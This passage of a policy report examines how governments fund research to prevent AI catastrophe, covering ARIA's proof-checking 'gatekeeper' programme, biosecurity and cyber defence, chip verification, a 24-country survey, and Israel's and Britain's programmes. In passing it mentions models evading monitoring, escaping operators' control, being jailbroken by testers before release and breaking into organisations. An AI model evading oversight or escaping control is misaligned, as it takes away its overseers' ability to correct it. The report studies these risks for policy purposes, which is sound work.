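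The plan was to let a powerful AI do the difficult work, and to check all of it before trusting it. It starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI will affect, covering the situations that can arise and how one leads to another. AI can help to write the model, but human experts have to audit it. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be. A proof certificate is the evidence that the AI system, acting in that world model, meets the specification. A verifier then checks the certificate. This program is simple enough for people to confirm that it works correctly. An untrustworthy AI can therefore search for the proof, because the verifier will reject a false one. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

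One of Dalrymple's sample specifications limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Suppose that the AI controls a robot arm in a factory, and that the specification allows an injury in at most one shift in 1,000. The world model contains three facts:

- A worker comes within reach of the arm in one shift out of ten.
- The arm then brakes, and the shift ends safely if the brake works.
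- The brake fails one time in 1,000, and somebody gets hurt.

The certificate can be a list of danger scores, one for each situation. An injury scores 1, a safe end to the shift 0, a worker within reach 0.001, and the start of the shift 0.0001. The verifier checks that each score is at least as high as the probability-weighted average of the scores that could come next. That average is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 with a worker within reach, and 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 at the start of the shift. Both scores pass, so the chance of an injury is at most the starting score, or one shift in 10,000, which is a tenth of what the specification allows.

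Now suppose the real brakes are worse than the engineers believed, and fail one time in 50. The true risk is one injury in 500 shifts, double the limit. The certificate still passes because the mathematics is correct, even though the description of the brakes is wrong. This is the main weakness of the approach. Dalrymple would let world models contain ranges of uncertainty, and require proofs that hold even in the worst case within the range. While running, the system would also compare incoming data with the world model, and switch to a more cautious backup controller when the main one failed its safety check. These measures help with errors that somebody anticipated.

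A person could check the factory example by hand. An electricity grid run by a neural network has far too many situations to list, so the AI would have to find a formula that scores them all. Such a formula is hard to find but much easier to check, and the programme depends on that difference.

The original ambition went well beyond factories. The plan was meant to prevent loss of control of AI, with an engineering project at its centre. Dalrymple hoped to show that countries could get much of the benefit of advanced AI while using it only behind gatekeepers. In a simple model of the choice facing rival powers, cooperation became rational if the work took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The resulting systems would then help defend humanity against any rogue AI.

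### How the programme changed

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It offered up to £3.5 million for the mathematical theory in the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists 22 funded projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) reports another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces. Nine teams began exploring applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The largest award was to be £18 million, for a non-profit that would train AI models to write world models and proofs.

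ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He thought companies would probably develop most of the necessary abilities without help, and that most likely no team would win the competition. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools. This was embarrassing given the original plan, but it was a good use of public money, and funders rarely ask whether a project is still necessary so close to the application deadline.

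ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. It had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but accepted that progress had proved this wrong. After taking over as director, Ammann published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Eight projects now share £22 million to attempt proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

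There is good evidence that proofs can protect software. An earlier programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, built systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter that carried people, and they survived sustained attack by expert hackers. Such proofs have always taken enormous effort for larger programs, and ARIA is betting that AI will make them much easier. The need is growing because AI can write code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program, a job that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks.

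Proofs are far less likely to make a general-purpose model safe. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in areas that experts already understood and could predict, such as power networks. But a chatbot talks to millions of people about any subject, and nobody can write a world model that covers everything they might do with its answers. Bengio and colleagues say that current methods are not practical for frontier systems. The programme is now better suited to protecting critical systems from dangerous AI than to making the AI itself safe. That protection is still worth having, because an escaped model would have to break through the same software that a criminal would.

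ARIA will publish the new plan's tools openly, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with them, because a proof is much harder to cheat on than an ordinary software test. Dalrymple sees this as good for everyone, since better models would produce more proofs. But this training would also make the models better at reasoning and programming, and a funder who takes spillover seriously should count that against the programme.

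### Defences against biological and cyber attack

Some research aims to make attacks fail whatever the AI does. In biology, one priority is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and investigates the customer if there is a match. Researchers can improve the comparison so that it catches disguised or unfamiliar sequences. A determined attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the measure works properly only if nearly every country adopts it.

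In cybersecurity, defenders use AI to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and get it to everyone who runs the software. Finding flaws has become much easier, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox showed. Getting repairs installed has not sped up as much, especially in water systems and other infrastructure that operators cannot easily switch off. Research money would probably now do the most good by speeding up installation.

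These defences are needed soon. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. So when a company finds that its newest model could help to make a biological weapon and adds safeguards, the world has perhaps a year before anyone can download a similar model without them. The same group wrote in July 2026 that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible within months or years.

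Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Their example, biology, is a good one, since a new pathogen can spread while researchers are still developing a vaccine. The argument is weaker for software, where a patch can fix millions of machines in a day. Dropping biological defence would still be a mistake, because even partial protection could save a huge number of lives, but a country shouldn't treat it as a substitute for keeping dangerous models out of circulation.

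### Checking agreements between states

Governments that agree to limit dangerous AI development might still not trust each other to comply. Research on this problem mostly concerns chips. A manufacturer could build a secure component into each AI chip to record who was using the chip, where it was and how much computing it was doing. The component would sign this record with a secret key, and a foreign inspector could check the signature. Encryption that protects data during processing could let the chip's owner prove that it was keeping to a limit without revealing its model or data.

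Research on verification would address the races between countries and companies that make every other danger worse. If each side could verify that the other had stopped, or was testing its models, it would have less reason to cut corners. A Halt would need a verification system, and so would much more modest agreements. The concentration of AI computing power helps, because the United States and China could cover most of the world's supply between them.

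Engineers still have to make these components efficient and get them into data centres, and older chips will lack them. An owner with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it. States could also hide chips, or find ways to train dangerous models with fewer of them, which is why Barnett and Scher put trends in computing needs among their most important questions. Trustworthy data from the chips that inspectors know about does not rule out a secret data centre. Arms inspectors have long faced the same kind of problem, and they usually combine several sources of evidence. Research can make cheating slower and more expensive, which may be enough if an agreement only has to hold for a few years.

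### What only governments would fund

Companies will pay for much of this agenda themselves, including ordinary alignment training, protection against hijacking and basic monitoring. Bengio and colleagues call reliability and security leading bottlenecks to adoption, so this work helps companies sell AI agents. Companies also have to assess their own models to comply with regulations and their own commitments.

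Secrecy is one good reason for governments to take part in this research. A realistic test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon requires details that no government should publish, and a good test of its hacking ability benefits from knowledge of what hostile states are attempting. A company can run the model, but officials with security clearance have to write some of the questions and judge some of the answers. Barnett and Scher mark some projects in their agenda as best suited to people inside the US government and others to AI developers.

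Access to very large amounts of compute is a weaker reason for national programmes to do this research, since the companies have more of it than most states. But an experiment on filtering training data, for example, may mean training several models from scratch, and a company has little reason to do that just to find out which filters work for everybody. University researchers have a reason to run such experiments but lack the compute. Public compute could let them do so with medium-sized models, though work on the most capable models will still need a company's cooperation.

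The case for public funding is strongest for work that nobody can sell. No customer will pay extra for a chip that sends information about its owner to a foreign inspector. A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully has higher costs than one that does not, and volunteers who maintain widely used software cannot afford to prove it correct. Interpretability has some commercial value, so companies will develop tools for their own models, but they have less reason to pay for a public contest that might show the tools don't work.

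Preparing for loss of control may be the most neglected item on the agenda. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers a range of hypothetical AI emergencies and what a government would need to be able to do in each. It concludes that existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber crises, but are much less ready for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would fail if it lacked any one of 12 of the 13 abilities rated. The numbers could easily change, because this was a small pilot that covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on the team's list, and the team did the rating itself. But the general result is believable, because governments have dealt with epidemics and hackers before, and none has had to shut down an AI system that was trying to keep running.

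## How many national programmes include such research?

Nearly half of the 24 countries in a survey published in November 2026, about 11, had stable arrangements for AI safety research. The survey counted safety research of every kind, so the number of governments paying for prevention research is probably smaller. Finding out what the research is meant to prevent requires reading each country's laws, strategies and government decisions. Outside Britain, the United States and China, these documents seldom mention catastrophe, and "safe" AI in them mostly means AI that is secure against hackers, fair to citizens or reliable enough for a hospital.

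### A survey of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues did the survey for the World Internet Conference, which describes itself as an international organisation founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing (World Internet Conference, 2026). It is close to the Chinese state, and China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote at its November summit, according to Tao and Yin (2026) in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. Most of the survey's writers work at Chinese universities and institutes, though one of the three project leaders is at Cambridge, and the contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

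Another of the leaders, Zeng Yi, is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (China Daily, 2025), and some of the writers came from there. So an AI safety institute helped to write a survey that gives countries credit for having AI safety institutes. This matters less because the grades come from yes-or-no questions about public records rather than from opinion. Qiao and colleagues published the questions, so another team could repeat the work.

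The survey covers 22 topics, one of which is safety research. For that topic there were six questions:

1. Does the country have a national institution, laboratory or dedicated programme for AI safety research?
2. Has the government set aside money for such research?
3. Has the government or a national institution published a method or framework for assessing AI risks?
4. Has either of them released a report on AI safety or risk since 2024?
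5. Have any institutions in the country published AI safety research since 2024?
6. Do any of them take part in international safety research or joint testing?

The answers put each country in one of five tiers:

| Tier | What a country needs for safety research |
|---|---|
| S | A national body or programme, dedicated money, a risk framework and an official report |
| A | A national body or programme and an official report, plus either money or a framework |
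| B | Any one of a national body or programme, a framework or an official report |
| C | Published research by institutions in the country, or a part in international work |
| D | Less than that |

The survey covers institutions that existed on 31 August 2026 and government actions from January 2024 to that date. Qiao and colleagues count the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements". Nearly half the countries had such arrangements for safety research. Under 40% had them for adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and about a fifth had them for risk mitigation and control over how AI is deployed. About two-thirds had them for setting technical standards.

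The six questions don't cover what kind of harm the research is about. A country would be in Tier S if it had a national institute that studied only bias in loan decisions, as long as the institute had its own budget and published a risk framework and a yearly report. A country whose government funded the world's best university research on loss of control would be in Tier C if it had no national programme, framework or official report. Qiao and colleagues reasonably list safety research among the topics relevant to catastrophic and existential risks, since a country needs researchers before it can study any danger, but having researchers doesn't show what they work on. A country can also reach Tier A without setting aside any money.

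The figure for risk mitigation is even less informative about research. A country can reach the top two tiers only if one of its authorities has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024, so the low figure mostly shows that few regulators have done this. Decisions by data-protection regulators count, so blocking a chatbot over privacy would meet the condition, but having an excellent plan for containing a dangerous model would not if the plan had never been used.

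The survey could also miss research that exists. A "no" means only that the team found no evidence in the sources it searched, and the survey excluded military AI. But the choice of countries probably makes such research look more common than it is worldwide. Qiao and colleagues chose the 24 countries partly because those countries publish enough information, and 13 of them are high-income. The team warns against applying the results to other countries. Russia is not in the sample, and neither are most poor countries, many of which have no AI strategy. The share of the world's governments with stable arrangements for safety research must be far below half.

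### What governments say the research is for

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union (EU), including most of the larger AI powers, warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Canada, France, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the signatories. Signing required no spending, so a better test is whether the programmes they fund at home include the warning. Their commitments range from no mention of catastrophe to an institute with its own staff. These can both come from the same government, because it issues many documents.

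Japan's main AI law, the "Act on the Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technologies", passed in 2025. Its examples of harm are criminal use, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, none of which is a catastrophe. Yet in February 2024 Japan had become one of the first countries to open an AI safety institute. It would therefore rank near the bottom in a comparison based only on the law, but near the top in one that counted institutes.

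Some governments have adopted a general safety principle without tying it to research. In September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" as one of the five principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy has a vaguer safety principle, under which nobody should deliberately use AI to harm people and harmful consequences should be minimised. This could cover anything from a faulty medical device to human extinction, and it doesn't help research funders choose between them.

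The EU went further, but through regulation. The preamble to its AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a legal duty to assess and reduce such risks. This commitment is much more specific than Russia's, but it leaves most of the research to the companies, including research that nobody will buy.

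Other governments treat the subject as a security task. In early 2025, France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, a network of existing state laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency. The office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister helps steer it. The French word *sécurité* can mean safety or security, so the name doesn't show which the institute is for. Security agencies are well placed to study biological and cyber attacks, but they have less experience with models that go wrong without an attacker's involvement.

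India approved a national AI programme in 2024 that funds research under a part called "Safe & Trusted AI". The first eight projects included work on reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and making models forget things they have learned. Most of this research is worthwhile but would fail the four-part test for prevention funding. The work on forgetting is the most likely exception, because the same methods might remove knowledge about biological weapons, although retraining the model could restore it. India would still get credit in the survey for all eight projects.

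Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a charity that has also run much of Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. Because the institute is concerned with advanced AI, its work is more likely than most of India's projects to qualify as research to prevent AI from threatening humanity, but its name and budget don't show how much of the work is about catastrophe.

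South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for its AI safety research institute, which the science minister may run to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI. That mandate covers catastrophes, but also ordinary hazards such as a badly designed delivery robot. Singapore named a university centre as its institute in 2024 and hosted the two meetings that produced the Singapore Consensus, so it has done more than most countries to define what prevention research is. As an example of Singapore's domestic work, Qiao and colleagues cite a "sandbox" for evaluating generative AI, a shared setting in which companies and testers can try out methods.

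The institutes of several countries cooperate in a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" from the name is weak evidence of a change in purpose, because a body can test for dangerous capabilities under any name. It does show that some governments would rather present the work as measurement.

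None of these laws, strategies and institutes has an explicit research goal of preventing a threat to humanity. The EU comes closest to naming the danger, in a law about companies' obligations. An institute with a vague mandate can still produce good prevention research if its leaders care about it. But when the budget is tight and a minister wants something done about deepfakes before an election, an official with no written goal about catastrophe has little to cite in defence of that research.

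### Israel's programme

Israel's national AI programme is a good example of a modern one because Israel rebuilt it during 2026, when governments had far more evidence about catastrophic risk than in 2021. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the budget of the previous programme, which ran from 2021, at about 1 billion new Israeli shekels. Its executive summary lists the country's main challenges in AI as a shortage of experts, a shortage of computing power and data, regulation, putting AI to use, and preparing ministries for change. Israel has evaluated the programme but not published the results, according to the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

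The programme did include safety. One of its five objectives was to prepare the country for AI, and the executive summary lists "Responsible and trustworthy AI" under that objective, alongside education, employment and regulation. The introduction gives nearly the same list, but with "safe artificial intelligence" in its place. The planners seem to have used the two phrases to mean the same thing, a matter of public readiness and citizens' rights. The document also leaves out defence, which other bodies handle separately, so we can't tell from it what the Israeli military is studying.

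By spring 2026, Israel's AI plans emphasised competition. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy for industry, warns of a "strategic risk" that Israel will lose its position in technology. The government then approved a first work plan for a new National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office. The plan covered talent, computing power and fast-track incubators, and its stated purpose was "to ensure Israel's technological superiority", according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*.

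The main decision came on 16 June 2026, when the cabinet approved a national programme with eight provisions, which Israel National News summarised:

| Provision | What the government committed to |
|---|---|
| Sovereign infrastructure | More computing power under national control, with a goal of 100,000 processors |
| Quantum computer | A national machine, built with Israeli technology as far as possible |
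| Alliances | More international cooperation, to make Israel a hub for developing and selling AI |
| Human capital | AI training from schools to the labour market |
| Labour market | A national mechanism for long-term policy on changes to jobs |
| Institute and hubs | A national AI institute, and "acceleration hubs" that turn problems into applied AI projects |
| Cyber and physical AI | A concentrated effort on "Cyber AI, Physical AI, and countering Deep Fake threats" |
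| Public services | AI tools to shorten waiting times and make government more efficient |

Physical AI is AI that acts in the physical world, for example in robots. Of the eight provisions, only those on cyber and jobs deal with dangers from AI technology itself. None of the eight mentions catastrophic risk, alignment or loss of control. The resolution might contain a sentence on the subject that the news summary left out, but it would be odd for the summary to omit a major research goal.

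Erez Askal, the retired brigadier general who heads the directorate, described two tracks of security work to an audience in Washington later that month, according to *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank. One was to make AI models safe to use, which meant "security for AI", and the other was to use AI to defend networks. So "safe" here meant protected from attackers. Askal also named AI ethics as an area where Israel intended to invest.

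Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu launched Israel's programme on 9 August, less than a month after OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing that their models had broken into real organisations. Israel National News reported that he gave its aims as "securing Israel as a global superpower" in AI and bringing prosperity to the economy and to Israel's citizens and children. He warned that countries that moved too slowly would be left behind, and compared the plan with Israel's earlier success in cybersecurity.

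Critics thought the plan was too small. It included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for two school grades and a scheme to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, of whom three had agreed to come. It had no itemised budget, according to The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*. A plan from the year before would have cost NIS 25 billion over five years, most of it for a supercomputer. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* called the new plan the fourth since 2019 and criticised it for ignoring the supercomputer, an Israeli language model and the electricity shortage. All three criticisms are about capability, so a government that acted on them would build more AI without necessarily studying its dangers.

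In November Israel opened the institute that the resolution had promised, the National Institute for Impact Oriented AI. It will work on nine national challenges, including health, ageing, education, national resilience, environment and climate, equality and economic growth, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The directorate wants to take on about ten missions a year and have five of the first ten in use within a year. Examples include teaching mathematics to fourth-graders, traffic on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. "National resilience" could in principle include preparing for an AI emergency, but the missions announced so far concern ordinary public services.

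This part of the programme also mentions trust. In the same month, Askal called for "fair AI that can be trusted", with clear responsibility for how it works and what it does. In Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, the people behind the strategy said their main challenge was making AI that works in theory dependable enough for doctors, farmers and power grids. Customers generally pay for this kind of reliability engineering, though a dependable grid would also make one kind of catastrophe less likely.

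The danger Askal warned of was that Israel would lose its sovereignty to foreign companies, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reported. He expects national infrastructure to run on AI within a few years, and said that whoever controls the AI "will control the switch of states". He proposed building more at home, including two gigawatts of energy infrastructure and a national foundation model, a large general model on which others build products. That might protect Israel from being cut off by a foreign supplier, but it would do nothing about a model that its own operators could not control, and it would give such a model access to more of the country's infrastructure.

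Israel's best claim to prevention research is therefore its security work. Attackers who poison or hijack models could cause a catastrophe through power stations and other critical systems run by AI, and research on these attacks could help prevent one. Israel is also unusually strong in cybersecurity. FDD argued that the United States needs partners like this because it has begun reviewing new models before release, and its evaluators must be able to recognise what makes a model dangerous. FDD was lobbying for closer cooperation between the two countries, but the argument is sound. However, companies already sell a great deal of AI security, and the government has not explained what public money would add. If the directorate paid for work that the market neglects, such as defending small water companies or testing whether models can escape their operators' control, Israel would have some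 prevention research, though not under that name.

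## How does the United Kingdom combine the two?

Unlike Israel's programme, Britain's includes a well-funded public body, the AI Security Institute, that studies how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The government also wants more AI companies, more computers and faster adoption, and it often announces funding for these goals and the institute together. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, the government put £2 billion into its main AI plan. The institute got £240 million of that, about an eighth, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

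### How catastrophe entered British policy

In 2021 the government wrote a short passage on long-term risk and promised to assess it. It took the subject much more seriously in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In April of that year Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. At first the taskforce was meant mainly to help Britain build and use its own large general-purpose models, but also to make sure they were safe.

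In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned existential threats. In June, he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI. By September the taskforce had "Frontier AI" in its name and was hiring researchers to test models. So Britain's main safety body started with money meant partly for building AI, and a handful of people redirected it within about five months.

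Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered misuse, loss of control and harm to society, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. A separate agreement was more useful to researchers. In it, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said partner governments could test their models before release. Tech Monitor reported that this agreement was not legally binding.

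The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave several reasons for creating it. Companies did their own safety research, but they had no common standard. Some tests required secret information that only governments had. Officials also could not make good policy about a technology they did not understand. These are good reasons, but they did not give the institute a right to see anyone's model.

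### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement to Parliament, the government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

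The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in London, objected that the AI Security Institute's work no longer covered bias. Other critics saw the new name as an attempt to please the American government. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained of too much hand-wringing about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The timing makes the critics' interpretation plausible but doesn't prove it.

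The change affected prevention research less than it seemed to. Work on bias would have failed the four-part test for prevention funding anyway, as would most work on fraud, which the government added. "Security" has not come to exclude loss of control, which was the greater worry. Five months after the name change, the institute launched its largest grant programme for alignment.

### The institute in late 2026

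Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the AI Security Institute. It had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, as the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The October 2026 budget added £120 million to the £240 million from the Spending Review, for a total of £360 million over several years.

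Its published research agenda covers both risks and solutions. Teams working on risks study cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, crime, models that act autonomously, AI's influence on people, and how well society would cope with AI failures. Teams working on solutions study safeguards that stop models from answering dangerous requests, ways to control untrusted models, and alignment. Other researchers try to make tests of AI models more reliable, and engineers maintain Inspect, free software for running the tests.

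Only some of this is prevention research. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which bears directly on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's publications page also lists RealityTest, released a few weeks later, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. People should be able to find out whether they are talking to a machine, but linking a failure to disclose this to a catastrophe requires several assumptions. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the £360 million is divided between the two kinds of work.

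The institute is legally a directorate of the science department, so ministers could close it, merge it or change its priorities without asking Parliament. In 2024 Kyle promised a bill that would make it an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers, and make the companies' testing agreements binding. By July 2025 the government's position had changed. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which the minister Feryal Clark, asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them.

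### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays outsiders to do research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, ARIA (the agency behind Safeguarded AI), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By then total funding was about £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million. The first round had funded about 60 projects in eight countries.

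A project could get up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, so that university researchers could run experiments they could not otherwise afford. The institute published a list of open problems and invited people from well outside machine learning to work on them. A complexity theorist, for example, might study whether a weak judge can reliably tell which of two much stronger AI debaters is honest. A cognitive scientist might look for systematic mistakes people make when they rate a model's answers, because a model trained on those ratings could learn to exploit the mistakes. Other problems concern how to monitor a model that may be trying to evade monitoring.

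Applicants first sent a short outline. The institute then invited promising applicants to write a full proposal for expert review, with advice from a board that included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Starting from a list of problems is a sensible way to choose proposals, because reviewers can ask whether each one would help to solve a problem on the list.

Most of these projects would do well on the four conditions for prevention funding. They address a named route, loss of control, and some of the work, such as a theorem about debate, has no obvious customer. The companies' contributions are harder to judge. They let public money support more research, and firms that have paid for a method may be more inclined to use it. But OpenAI is paying £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, for research on a problem that its own products create. If it values the work that much,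 it might have paid for some of it without a government programme. The whole project is also small, worth less than half of what the government added in October 2026 to its fund for investing in British AI companies.

### What the capability side gets

The UK's main programme for building AI capability is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which has 50 recommendations. According to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, about £1 billion of the plan's £2 billion is for public compute, to expand the AI Research Resource (a group of national computers for researchers and start-ups) at least twentyfold by 2030. Up to £500 million more is for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs domestic companies to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology.

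The unit behaves much like an investor. By June 2026 it had bought stakes in three companies and supported six others, according to the then chancellor, Reeves, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. In August it was given a £100 million competition for start-ups with ideas for improving public services, announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Reeves had also set a goal for the UK to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies.

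A £1.1 billion hardware plan published in June 2026 includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due in 2030, and £120 million to help British firms design and test chips, CFOtech UK reported. Some of this may overlap with the £1 billion for compute, since governments often announce the same money twice. Allowing for that, compute, hardware and sovereign AI together get between about £1.7 billion and £2.7 billion, roughly five to eight times what the institute gets. If biosecurity and Safeguarded AI count as prevention too, the figure falls to three to five times.

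None of these schemes is aimed at building the world's most capable model, so British capability spending probably does little to bring a catastrophe closer. Some of it helps safety researchers directly. In 2023 the government promised the institute priority access to the national computers, and university safety researchers need the same chips as start-ups. The stronger objection is that a minister who wants the fastest adoption in the G7 has a reason to play down anything that might make hospitals and businesses hesitate.

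### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the new chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £600 million for AI. The security items below are from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and most of the rest are from Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026).

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
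|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity | £65 million | Surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding security flaws in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence |
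| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement | £60 million | Buying research and development |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Work with mayoral authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Research on AI and the economy |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Training |

The first five items come to £415 million, about two-thirds of the total. The budget itself added £24 million for cybersecurity in public services and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The unit will detect AI agents operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Its funding is small, but it goes to preparing for loss of control, one of the most neglected parts of the prevention agenda.

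Only some of the £415 million could be called prevention research. The institute's share comes closest, along with the biosecurity money, since no customer pays to watch for new pathogens. The cyber money has mixed purposes. Finding flaws in the power grid's software is prevention if somebody then repairs them, but £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British AI and security companies, which looks a lot like industrial policy. Much of the rest will pay for equipment and operations.

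OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice its public funding. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They will let scientists use the best models available, but they also make a second British safety body dependent on the companies whose models the first one tests.

### Experts inside the government

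The best argument for the British arrangement is that the prime minister can get technical advice from people who have tested the newest models and do not work for the companies selling them. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

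Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, in an exchange that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control. The agreement would cover transparency and independent checks on developers, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This effort may fail, but ministers take the danger far more seriously than they did in 2021, in large part because the government now employs people who understand the subject.

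*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Hiring such people was an achievement, because the civil service pays less than AI companies. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its findings can reach Downing Street without passing through several layers of officials.

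Parliament has benefited less from this. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting with the institute, requested in July, was still unconfirmed after almost two months. If MPs cannot question the researchers, they have to rely on ministers' accounts of the findings.

### Dependence on the companies

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and it can't stop a release whatever it finds. In a June 2026 debate published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place.

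The release may still have been reasonable, because skilled testers nearly always find some way past a model's safeguards, and a developer can fix a flaw or decide that it matters little. The problem is that Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, after a public body had helped find it.

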